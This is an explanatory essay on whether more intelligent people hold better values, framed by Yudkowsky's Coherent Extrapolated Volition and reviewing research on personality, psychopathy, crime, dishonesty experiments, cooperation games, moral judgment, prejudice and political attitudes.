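# Intelligence, wisdom and whether better thinking produces better values

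## What is being asked when we ask whether smarter people have better values?

Philosophers have long discussed the link between intelligence and moral character. Psychologists have studied it more recently by comparing people's scores on mental tests with their behavior, personalities and beliefs. This comparison bears on the practical question of whether people would have better values if they knew more and thought faster. Some philosophers define what is good for people, or what they really value, as what they would want if they were thinking under better conditions. This approach is called idealization, and much of its appeal depends on better thinking leading to good values.

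In a well-known version of the idea, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. It would also take into account how people want their wishes to be worked out.

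Yudkowsky explains the clauses with examples. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a Fred who knew more would ask for box B. "Thought faster" also covers thinking smarter, with more neurons or computing power behind the same mental processes. For the clause about the people we wished we were, Fred decides to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky imagines Fred's hatred fading, predicts that this calmer Fred would be horrified by the plan, and concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred really wants. This conclusion depends on an aspiration Fred already has, and more facts or a quicker mind might not have given it to him. None of the clauses mentions wisdom, which psychologists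 measure separately from intelligence.

Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", but adds that he is not sure about this part. Although psychologists cannot carry out the extrapolation, they can check whether people who already know more and think better than others also behave better or care about better things.

### General intelligence

"Smarter" has a fairly exact meaning in this research. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) cites a definition of intelligence as a very general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience. A statistical finding supports this definition. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400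 twentieth-century studies and found the same pattern in all of them. General intelligence, or *g*, is what the tests measure in common. When people of widely varying ability take a varied set of tests, *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences in their scores. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to particular tests, and error, which includes the effect of having a good day.

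In a set of intelligence tests, people might repeat a string of digits backwards, copy a pattern with blocks, turn numbers into symbols against the clock, define words and find the rule behind a series of abstract shapes. Researchers then extract the common component statistically, or just use a total score. Two quite different sets of tests rank people in much the same order, and the ranking lasts, with scores at age 11 correlating at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80. Researchers don't know why people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Deary and colleagues also warn against stretching the concept, since the tests don't measure many of the differences between people, mental and otherwise. None of the tests described here measures what a person wants or cares about, so a link between test scores and values would be an empirical finding and could not follow from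 the definition of intelligence.

### Four ways of measuring moral quality

Moral quality has no comparable set of tests. The term here covers honest, fair and cooperative conduct, good character traits and defensible moral attitudes. Researchers study it by observing conduct, collecting personality ratings, asking for moral judgments and surveying social attitudes. A person who looks good by one method may not look good by another.

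Studies of observed conduct record what people actually do, usually with money at stake, but they cover a narrow range of behavior. The conduct often lasts ten minutes and involves a few dollars. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and found further limitations. In most of the designs, the lie has no clear victim because the money comes from the experimenter's budget. In one popular design, people count how many number puzzles they solved and pay themselves accordingly, so an honest miscount looks like a lie. Laboratory studies found more dishonesty than field studies did. There were also substantial signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones.

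Personality ratings cover months or years of a person's life, while an experiment covers minutes. But people usually rate themselves, and someone who lies for money may also lie on a questionnaire or sincerely think too well of himself.

In tests of moral judgment, people read a dilemma or a list of acts and judge what is right. These tests measure what people endorse, but not what they do when the right act would require a sacrifice. If a test also gives credit for sophisticated justifications, verbal ability alone can raise the score, and a correlation between scores and intelligence is then weak evidence about morality.

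Surveys of social attitudes cover views on minorities, punishment, freedom of speech or politics. They reach large and varied samples cheaply, but they don't measure private conduct, and respondents may give the answer they think is respectable. The questions also have no agreed right answers, and better questionnaires would not change that.

### How a cheating task works

In a cheating task, people are paid according to a private outcome they report, so lying can be detected only in the group's results. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, devised the version that many later researchers copied. Students in Zurich each rolled a die with no experimenter in the room, then typed in the number from their first roll. They received that number in Swiss francs for a one to five, and nothing for a six. The experimenters invited them to keep rolling, supposedly to check that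 the die was fair, so the face left showing would not reveal the first roll.

An honest group would claim each of the six payments about 16.7% of the time. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% claimed the full five francs and only 6.4% claimed nothing. Two estimates follow from these figures:

- *Honest people.* Nobody has a financial reason to claim nothing falsely, and honest people roll a six one time in six. Six times 6.4% puts the honest share at about 39%.
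- *Full liars.* People who claim five francs whatever they roll add to the excess above 16.7% only when they rolled something else, which happens five times in six. Scaling the excess up by 6/5 gives at most 22%.

Most of the other participants were somewhat dishonest. About 27% claimed four francs, again well above a sixth, so some people lied but claimed one franc less than they could have.

However, a modest claim can reflect motives other than honesty. In one variant, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi removed the die and let 34 people choose a payment. Five took less than the maximum even though taking it required no lie, perhaps because they disliked looking greedy. A single session also doesn't reveal a fixed trait. Among 111 people who came back for a second session, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%.

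The basic pattern has still held up well. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 papers with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries and found that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to 50 dollars made no difference.

A task that exposes no individual liar can still show what kind of person lies. Take a version with a single winning outcome, and let *p* be the chance of getting it honestly and *d* the share of people prepared to lie. The share who claim the prize is

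*d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*

because liars always claim it and honest people claim it when they are lucky. Suppose the task is a coin toss, and 40% of people who score low on some trait would lie, against 10% of people who score high. Then 70% of the low scorers and 55% of the high scorers claim the prize. A real gap of 30 points has shrunk to 15, since luck makes half of the honest people look just like liars.

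Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, used this formula to undo the shrinkage in the raw data of 16 studies with 5,002 responses. They focused on honesty-humility, a questionnaire trait covering sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Each one-unit rise on the scale went with about half the odds of lying (an odds ratio of 0.53). That is some reassurance about personality ratings, at least for this trait. None of the other basic traits they examined improved the prediction once honesty-humility was in the model.

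### What a correlation tells us

Most findings on intelligence and moral quality are reported as a correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures go together. Zero means no linear relation. Deary and colleagues report that intelligence at about age 11 correlates with school examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, and with length of life at about 0.15 to 0.2. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4%. At that correlation, if both measures follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on one has a 56% chance of being in the top half on the other. This can matter a good deal across a whole country, but it is only slightly better than chance for judging an individual.

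Measurement error generally pulls a correlation towards zero. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is a number from 0 to 1 for how consistently a measure works. The honesty-humility questionnaire in the analysis by Heck and colleagues had a reliability of 0.74. If an intelligence test had a reliability of 0.90 and the observed correlation between the two were 0.15, the corrected correlation would be 0.18. Corrected figures estimate the relation between the traits themselves and so are higher than raw ones, which means two studies may seem to disagree because one reports corrected figures and the other raw ones. The correction doesn't help if a questionnaire measures the wrong thing.

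Even a perfectly measured correlation compares different people, while the question about refined values concerns how one person changes. The correlation may not hold within one person, for two reasons.

People with high scores tend to differ from others in schooling, health and family income, and any of these might produce the better conduct. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured. They can also look for a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a change in the school-leaving age, that gives similar people different treatment.

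The other, less familiar reason is that a pattern across people can be absent, or even reversed, within each of them. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give the example of speed and accuracy. Faster people are often more accurate, yet when any one of them hurries, accuracy falls. In their data on more than 4,000 children, some links between brain activity and self-control also reversed when they moved from comparing children to following each child from moment to moment. The two levels do sometimes agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* uses the example of height and weight, since taller people are heavier and a growing child also gains weight. But agreement has to be established case by case. The two levels are easy to confuse when discussing general intelligence, because psychologists derive it from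 differences between people and then, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes, often treat it as an ability at work inside each person.

If intelligent people turn out to cheat less, the reason may be that they have comfortable lives and little need of the money. Making a dishonest man more intelligent, without changing anything else about him, might only make him better at hiding his dishonesty. Coherent extrapolated volition also requires us to generalize from the human range of ability to thinking well beyond it, where there is nobody to test.

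### Better by what standard?

Calling one attitude better than another requires a standard, and we can't get that standard from measurement. If "better values" just means the values that intelligent people hold, then smarter people have better values by definition and there is no point in researching the question. If it means the researcher's own values, a positive correlation with intelligence shows only that more intelligent people tend to agree with the researcher.

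Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem. He refuses to give an AI a fixed list of moral principles, partly because the programmers might get the list wrong and partly because a short list would leave out most of what people care about. Yet he also writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, citing racial segregation on buses as something we have left behind, and he wants extrapolation to expose present customs that our descendants would find just as shocking. That judgment already relies on a standard that did not come from the extrapolation. The standard is a reasonable one, since a person can be sure about segregation while being unsure about much else.

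Some standards are fairly uncontroversial. Nearly every moral outlook condemns cheating for gain and harming people without good reason, so if more intelligent people did less of either, few would dispute that this counted in intelligence's favour. The tasks used to measure such behaviour are more open to doubt than the standard, because taking an extra franc from a university is a mild wrong and may be weak evidence about graver ones.

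If high scorers favoured lower taxes or looser immigration rules, we would need a separate argument that those policies are right before we could say that high scorers had better values. People also disagree, though less visibly, about whether stronger moral concern is better. Someone who reacts strongly to disloyalty, disrespect and indecency may be more conscientious than others or just more censorious. If intelligent people reacted less strongly, some readers would call that open-mindedness and others indifference. Tolerance is less contested, since many people count it as a virtue, but a survey has to ask about particular groups, and the same respondent can look tolerant or intolerant depending on which groups the researcher chose.

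## Do more intelligent people behave better?

*Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability* recounts that the early psychologist Edward Thorndike suggested virtues and social skills would go with mental ability. Psychologists now have enough data to check this, and more intelligent people score hardly any higher for kindness or honesty on personality questionnaires. Intelligence is more clearly linked to conduct, since more intelligent people commit fewer crimes and, in some experiments, cooperate more. But people can behave well for reasons other than good values, so we also need to ask why they do it.

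### Kindness and honesty on questionnaires

Most personality researchers sort traits into five broad groups, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness comes closest to moral character. Its two main parts are compassion (caring about others) and politeness (respecting them and following rules of conduct). Honesty-humility, the trait that predicted lying in cheating tasks, belongs to a rival scheme with six groups.

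Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 samples with 162,636 participants who had taken an intelligence test and rated their own personality on one of four well-known questionnaires. Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Of Anchors & Sails*, used a much wider range of questionnaires and sorted them into 79 traits. These are the raw correlations with general intelligence:

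| Trait | Anglim and colleagues | Stanek and Ones, without their largest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Compassion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Politeness | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Honesty-humility | 0.02 | no figure |

The estimate of zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness is precise. It is based on 196 samples with about 110,000 people, and its 95% confidence interval is −0.01 to 0.02. Openness has a clearer link to intelligence, but mainly because it includes an interest in ideas, which correlates with intelligence at 0.25 on the most common questionnaire. Intelligent people tend to enjoy thinking, but that is little evidence of how they treat others. Openness also covers liberal and unconventional views, which are attitudes rather than conduct.

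The two analyses seem to disagree only on compassion, and the table understates the disagreement. In their main analysis, Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.26 between compassion and intelligence, corrected for measurement error. This would be one of the largest links between intelligence and any moral trait. However, over 99% of the 357,568 people behind the figure came from Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students. When Stanek and Ones exclude this study in an appendix, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), the correlation drops to −0.01.

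Project Talent's result deserves some weight because its sample was large and representative. But the other 16 samples don't reproduce it, and one questionnaire given to one generation of teenagers is a weak basis for a general claim. The correlation of 0.10 that Anglim and colleagues found is also uncertain, as it comes from ten samples with about 3,000 people. On another questionnaire, they found a correlation of 0.01 for compassion. On a third, with more than 28,000 people, the correlations were −0.07 for altruism and −0.05 for tender-mindedness.

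### Are clever people more manipulative?

Some psychologists have suspected that intelligence makes people worse. They study the Dark Triad, three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without firm moral standards), narcissism (feeling superior and wanting to dominate) and psychopathy (callousness, deceit and impulsive antisocial behavior). Manipulating people seems to require intelligence, and a clever person might also avoid the usual consequences of being unpleasant. But people who can't succeed by respectable means might also turn to manipulation.

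*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas, which it calls the "evil genius" and "compensatory" hypotheses. It combined 48 samples totaling 10,313 people and found average correlations between −0.05 and 0.03, none statistically significant. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies, most about psychopathy, and also found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three traits as a whole. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, according to Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies online.

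*Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and total psychopathy. But more intelligent people scored slightly higher on the interpersonal component, which covers glib charm and grandiosity, and slightly lower on the affective one, which covers callousness and lack of remorse. Michels also found a small negative correlation between intelligence and the part of psychopathy that covers impulsiveness and an antisocial way of life.

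Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.13, between intelligence and antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed in people who persistently break rules and disregard others. The diagnosis depends heavily on what people have done, including breaking the law, so the correlation partly reflects conduct.

### How much is a correlation of 0.07?

Suppose that we reverse the psychopathy scale, so that a high score means a person is *less* psychopathic. The correlation with intelligence is then 0.07. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the share of people in the top half for intelligence who are also in the top half on the trait is

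1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = 0.07, about 52% of people in the top half for intelligence would score on the better side of the median, compared with about 48% of those in the bottom half. Choosing a business partner by intelligence would therefore barely improve our chances of avoiding a psychopathic one. Even the correlation of 0.17 for openness gives only 55% against 45%.

Intelligence and kindness could be related even if the correlation between them is near zero, for example if people of average intelligence were the kindest. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relationships like this between intelligence and personality and found very little sign of them.

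### Could a stronger link be hidden?

Bad questionnaires could hide a real connection, but these are fairly reliable, so random error isn't a serious problem. Correcting for the average reliabilities that Anglim and colleagues report, 0.85 for broad traits and 0.88 for intelligence, leaves the correlation between intelligence and honesty-humility at 0.02. The questionnaires also predict conduct to some extent, as honesty-humility scores do for lying. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), which covers 245 samples, O'Boyle and colleagues found that people who scored higher on the dark traits behaved worse at work, including more theft and abuse of colleagues.

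Intelligent people may also fill in questionnaires differently, which is harder to rule out. They may be better at spotting the answer that makes them look good, particularly when they want a job. Anglim and colleagues cite an analysis of real and simulated job selection in which the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness was 0.06, compared with about zero in general. But this bias would make intelligent people look better than they are, so it can't explain why the usual correlation is so low. Intelligent people might instead judge themselves more strictly, which would bias the results the other way. Ratings by people who know them would help to settle this, and O'Boyle and colleagues recommend such ratings for future research.

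Restricted samples are another possible explanation. University students differ less in intelligence than the general population, and correlations usually shrink when people in a sample are similar. Anglim and colleagues didn't correct for this, because they rarely had the necessary information, but they expected the reduction to be small. If a sample had only two-thirds of the population's spread in intelligence, a correlation of 0.02 in the sample would mean about 0.03 in the population.

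It is more troubling that O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, because the Dark Triad was meant to describe ordinary people. If low intelligence and severe antisocial behavior occur together mainly in those groups, the connection would not show up in an analysis without them. The analysis of antisocial personality disorder suggests that this happens to some extent, though the correlation is a modest −0.13.

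Opposing components could also cancel each other out, and in psychopathy they partly do. Stanek and Ones suggest that this happens in agreeableness too, because compassion goes with higher ability and politeness with lower ability, leaving a total near zero. But their case for compassion depends largely on Project Talent. When they leave it out, the corrected correlations with inductive reasoning, the ability to find a rule behind examples, are −0.05 for compassion and −0.12 for politeness, so the two can't cancel. Honesty-humility also has little to cancel, since the correlations are about zero for sincerity, fairness and modesty and 0.06 for avoiding greed.

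Groups can differ from these averages. O'Boyle and colleagues found that more intelligent students were slightly more Machiavellian (a correlation of 0.08), while more intelligent people outside universities were slightly less so (−0.04). Clearer Thinking found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and narcissism in a sample of 701 people, which is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size. The link may therefore be real in some groups or on some tests, but there is little reason to expect a strong one in people generally.

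### Intelligence and crime

The link is clearer when researchers count crimes rather than rely on what people think of themselves. People with criminal records have lower average intelligence scores than people without them. Violent crime is wrong by almost any standard, so this is some of the best evidence that more intelligent people behave better. But it is hard to tell whether intelligence itself causes the difference.

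In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) linked the intelligence test scores of about 700,000 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 to national records of convictions for violent crime. Nearly all Swedish men took the test at about 18, when the army assessed them for military service. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions, with a coefficient of −0.19.

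Poverty seems to explain little of the link between low test scores and crime, although poor children may do worse on tests and also have more reasons to turn to crime. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for the family's social and economic position, the coefficient only moved from −0.19 to −0.18.

They then compared full brothers, who usually grow up with the same parents, income and neighborhood. The more intelligent brother was less likely to have a conviction, so the family doesn't explain the whole link, but the coefficient was only −0.10. Roughly half of the original link seems to come from things brothers share, including some of their genes as well as their home. The comparison also shows that a family's measured income and status don't capture everything about it that matters.

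The remaining half could be an effect of intelligence, but brothers can differ in other ways. One might have had a head injury, fallen in with a violent group of friends or been much unhappier at school. Any of these could lower his test score and make him more likely to commit a crime.

School probably explains part of the link. A boy who finds lessons hard is likely to leave earlier, and leaving early seems to increase crime. *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (Hjalmarsson, Holmlund and Lindquist, 2015) examines a natural experiment in Sweden, where a reform lengthened compulsory schooling at different times in different places. Among men, an extra year of school reduced the likelihood of a conviction by about 7% and of a prison sentence by about 16%. Intelligence may therefore reduce crime partly by keeping people in school and giving them better ways to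 earn a living. In that case, more intelligent men have more to lose from a conviction, but they don't necessarily object to crime more strongly.

*IQ and Delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) tested whether offenders have lower intelligence scores only because cleverer offenders avoid getting caught. It compared police records with what a group of young New Zealanders, followed since birth, reported about their own offences. Those who admitted to offences but had escaped the police had scores much like those of the offenders the police knew about, and both groups scored below the young people who reported little or no offending. This is good evidence that escaping detection does not explain the difference in scores, at least for ordinary teenage crime. It is weaker evidence about fraud, insider trading or tax evasion, which people need a responsible job or some money to commit and which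 the police may be slower to detect.

### Intelligence and cheating

Cheating tasks avoid some of these problems because they give everyone the same chance to be dishonest. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2017) ran one with 427 Israeli soldiers. Each soldier rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point earned him half an hour of extra leave on Thursday afternoon, so a soldier who rolled a one could gain two and a half hours by claiming a six. Soldiers with higher entrance scores, which the army bases partly on tests of mental ability, reported lower numbers on average. Ruffle and Tobol found the same pattern among 156 civilians who rolled for cash.

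This supports the idea that intelligent people are more honest, but it has other explanations. Reporting a six might look suspicious, and a cleverer soldier might be quicker to realize this and settle for a four. A soldier with a good position in the army may also be more careful about his reputation, even when nobody can prove that he lied. The task can't separate these motives from a dislike of lying.

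The result is also hard to reconcile with the questionnaire findings. Honesty-humility predicts lying but has almost no correlation with intelligence. If more intelligent people do lie less, the reason is probably something other than this trait, such as caution or less need for the reward. One experiment with soldiers and a smaller one with civilians aren't enough to establish whether they do, and researchers have found different patterns for creativity, which is related to intelligence but distinct from it.

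### Does cooperation come from kindness or foresight?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. In a single round, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When the same two people play repeatedly, even selfish players can have a reason to cooperate, because a player who betrays in one round may face retaliation in the next.

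Suppose each player gets 4 points when both cooperate and 2 when both betray, and a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5. After each round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. A player who always cooperates can expect 16 points against a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then always betrays. A player who always betrays gets 5 points from the same partner in the first round and about 6 from the rest, for a total of about 11. The betrayer therefore finishes about 5 points worse off on average, despite gaining an extra point in the first round.

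Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used a game of this kind in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They tested students' abstract reasoning, then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them the basis for the division. Members of each group played repeated games with one another for money. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose to a high level in the higher-scoring groups but was much lower in the others.

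This large difference in conduct may not reflect a difference in moral quality. If the more intelligent players had cooperated out of kindness, they should also have cooperated more than the less intelligent players when there was less to gain from it. In an earlier version of the work, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the same researchers reduced the chance of another round. In our example, a 50% chance would leave a cooperator with 8 points and a betrayer with 7, shrinking the advantage of patience from 5 points to 1. With the lower chance, the researchers found no difference in cooperation between the more and less intelligent groups.

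Proto and colleagues found similar results in their 2019 experiments, which also had students play other repeated games. Intelligence made a large difference when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. They also grouped students by agreeableness, and the more agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but this advantage faded. Kindness seems to have had some effect early on, but the ability to think ahead and stick to a good strategy seems to have mattered more in the long run.

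Foresight of this kind is still valuable. A person who keeps promises because he expects to need his neighbors again is a better neighbor than one who doesn't think ahead. But this gives him reason to behave well only while he expects to meet them again, and cooperation may benefit only the people cooperating. Two companies that compete in the same market year after year are also playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and when they learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more.

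## Do more intelligent people hold more tolerant or more moral attitudes?

People can behave well out of foresight or caution, so their conduct doesn't always reveal what they value. Psychologists have also asked people directly what they think is right, how they feel about other groups and how they want society to work. Some of these answers vary with intelligence more than scores for kindness or honesty do. But it is often unclear whether the more intelligent people gave the better answers.

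### Weaker moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people judge right and wrong by a few basic intuitions. The theory's revised questionnaire covers six: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes how Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates gave this questionnaire to two groups of British adults. In the first group, 802 people filled it in, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 people completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

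In both groups, Zakharin and Bates found that more intelligent people endorsed all six foundations less. The links were modest and about the same for men and women. People with high verbal ability scored especially low on purity. Zakharin and Bates had also considered that intelligence might have no link with the foundations, that it might go with stronger endorsement of all six, or that it might go with more concern for care and equality but less for the other four. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, had proposed something similar to this last possibility. They suggested that people who rarely question their intuitions put more weight on foundations such as loyalty and purity but no more on care.

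More intelligent people may seem less concerned about the moral foundations because they care less about morality, or because they rely less on gut reactions and hesitate to agree that loyalty or authority matters until they know the details. It is hard to separate these explanations using the questionnaire, because someone who has never felt loyal to anyone and someone who worries about loyalty to bad causes may both give loyalty a low rating. The personality research is some evidence against the first explanation. If intelligent people cared much less about others, they should score lower for agreeableness, and they don't. A third possibility is that less intelligent people agree more readily with statements of any kind, which would make more intelligent people look less concerned about all six foundations.

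A larger study seems to suggest the opposite. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that among more than 15,000 Australian adults, the more intelligent were more likely to endorse benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general) and less likely to value security, tradition and conformity.

These results may be compatible, because researchers who study personal values often score each value relative to the person's other values. Suppose Ann rates care at 4 out of 5 and purity at 2, while Bob rates both at 4.5. Ann endorses both less strongly than Bob, but only she puts care above purity. If intelligent people are like Ann, they feel less strongly about moral principles in general but put other people's welfare ahead of tradition. A traditionalist could reasonably say that these values are different from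 their own but no better.

### Killing one person to save several

Other researchers ask people to choose between moral principles. In a typical dilemma, killing one person would save several others. Approving of the killing is the consequentialist answer, which puts the outcome first, and refusing is the deontological answer, which puts rights and duties first. The influential dual-process model attributes refusal to a fast emotional reaction and approval to slower deliberation. If the model is right, we might expect intelligent people to approve more often, since they are better at deliberating.

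In *Bright mind, moral mind?*, Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in three studies with a total of 675 people. In two, Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve as many logic problems as they could. In the third, North Americans from an online labor market took a ten-item vocabulary test. People in two of the three studies rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person and how appropriate it would be to refuse.

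The remaining study dealt with the problem that someone might approve of a killing because he doesn't much mind killing. It compared dilemmas in which the harm does a lot of good, such as torturing someone to stop a bomb from exploding, with dilemmas in which it does little, such as torturing someone to stop him vandalizing a bus stop. A person's consequentialist score is the share of the nearly pointless harms they reject minus the share of the useful harms they reject. Someone who rejects 90% of the nearly pointless harms and 40% of the useful ones scores 0.5, while someone who approves of every harm scores zero.

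Across the three studies, the correlation between intelligence and consequentialist judgment was −0.02. Small samples can miss a real link, so Bostyn and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the data were 7.2 times as likely if there was no link as if there was the expected positive link. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of no link is now about 88%. The Bayes factor depends on how strong a link one expected, and it ranged from 2.7 to about 200 under other assumptions. The results also varied between the studies, and three studies are too few to explain why.

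Bostyn and colleagues suggest that the motivation to think matters more than the ability. People who enjoy thinking may take longer over a dilemma, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. *Personality and Moral Judgment* partly supports this, as its two studies of 843 people in total found that consequentialist judgments were associated with intellectual curiosity and engagement.

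The lack of correlation is informative because, whichever answer we think is right, more intelligent people were no more likely to give it. A strong correlation would not have settled much about better values, because philosophers disagree about which answer is right. Bostyn and colleagues also cite several studies in which people with more empathic concern were less willing to sacrifice anyone. The lack of correlation may not hold for real decisions, where people don't know the outcomes in advance and have to live with them.

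### Prejudice against which groups?

Intelligence is more clearly linked to lower prejudice. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies of 27,011 people in total and found an average correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice (95% confidence interval −0.23 to −0.16). The link was especially strong for ethnocentrism, a general prejudice against other ethnic groups.

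In *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, Hodson and Busseri analyzed two nationally representative British datasets with 15,874 people and found that those with lower intelligence in childhood expressed more racism as adults. They argue that less intelligent children grow up to hold more socially conservative views and have less contact with other groups, and that both make them more prejudiced. Adult racism can't have lowered test scores from childhood, but a poor or isolated childhood might have affected both the scores and the racism.

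Whether more intelligent people appear more tolerant may depend on which groups researchers ask about. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* (Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier work by Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford, who found that people of high ability tended to dislike groups seen as conservative, while people of low ability tended to dislike groups seen as liberal. So although most people regard racism as wrong, the finding that more intelligent people express less of it may be weaker evidence of better values than it seems.

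Cassario and colleagues then examined large American election surveys from 2012 and 2016. Respondents took a ten-item vocabulary test and rated their feelings about more than 20 groups, including feminists and Christian fundamentalists, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Other Americans had rated how liberal or conservative each group seemed. Across all the groups, ability made almost no difference to how warmly people felt, but it did make a difference to how strongly some people favored groups on their own political side. The table shows how many points warmer people felt toward groups at their own end of the political scale than toward groups at the opposite end. "Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above average ability.

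| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, lower ability | 12 | 30 |
| Liberals, higher ability | 38 | 51 |
| Conservatives, lower ability | 34 | 34 |
| Conservatives, higher ability | 44 | 33 |

More able liberals took sides much more strongly than less able liberals. Among conservatives, the difference was smaller in 2012 and absent in 2016. Cassario and colleagues suggest that able people know more about politics and so find it easier to tell which groups are their opponents.

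This undermines the claim that intelligent people are more tolerant of everyone. It does less damage to the claim that they have better attitudes, because some dislikes are worse than others. Someone who dislikes fundamentalists for their beliefs might have a reason they could defend to them, but there is no such reason for disliking people for their ancestry. Tolerance can also mean respecting the rights of people one dislikes, such as a fundamentalist's right to preach. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found more intelligent people readier to support freedom of speech for groups across the political spectrum.

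### Intelligence and politics

More intelligent people tend to be more liberal on social questions. Onraet and colleagues combined 67 studies with 84,017 people and found a correlation of −0.20 between cognitive ability and right-wing social attitudes. The correlation was stronger for authoritarianism (−0.30), which combines submission to authority, attachment to convention and hostility to people who break it, than for conservatism (−0.13).

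On economic questions, by contrast, *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2022) combined 20 studies with 46,426 people and found a weak correlation of 0.07 between cognitive ability and conservative views. A general tendency for intelligent people to lean left or right would not explain both results.

Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 families in Minnesota, some with adopted children, to find out whether intelligence changes political views. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics in their early thirties. Across the whole sample, including parents, people whose IQ was one standard deviation higher (about 15 points) were on average 0.35 standard deviations further left on a combined political scale.

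When the researchers compared siblings, the difference shrank to 0.26 for the same gap in IQ, but the more intelligent sibling was still further left on average, and also less authoritarian. As with the brothers in the crime study, a shared family background can't explain this difference. Edwards and colleagues also cite a study of around 700 Swedish siblings in which the link was about as strong within families as between them.

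Genes and experiences that only one sibling had could still affect both IQ and politics. Of the 213 pairs with complete data, 131 included at least one adopted child, so most siblings shared a home but not their genes. Even full siblings inherit different genes, some of which might affect both intelligence and a trait such as openness, which could then shape political views.

To rule out differences in upbringing and experience, Edwards and colleagues used polygenic scores, which predict a trait from a person's DNA by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so once we adjust for the parents' average score, the remaining differences in children's scores are close to random, and the children's experiences can't have influenced them. Children who scored higher relative to their parents' average were more socially liberal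 and less authoritarian as adults.

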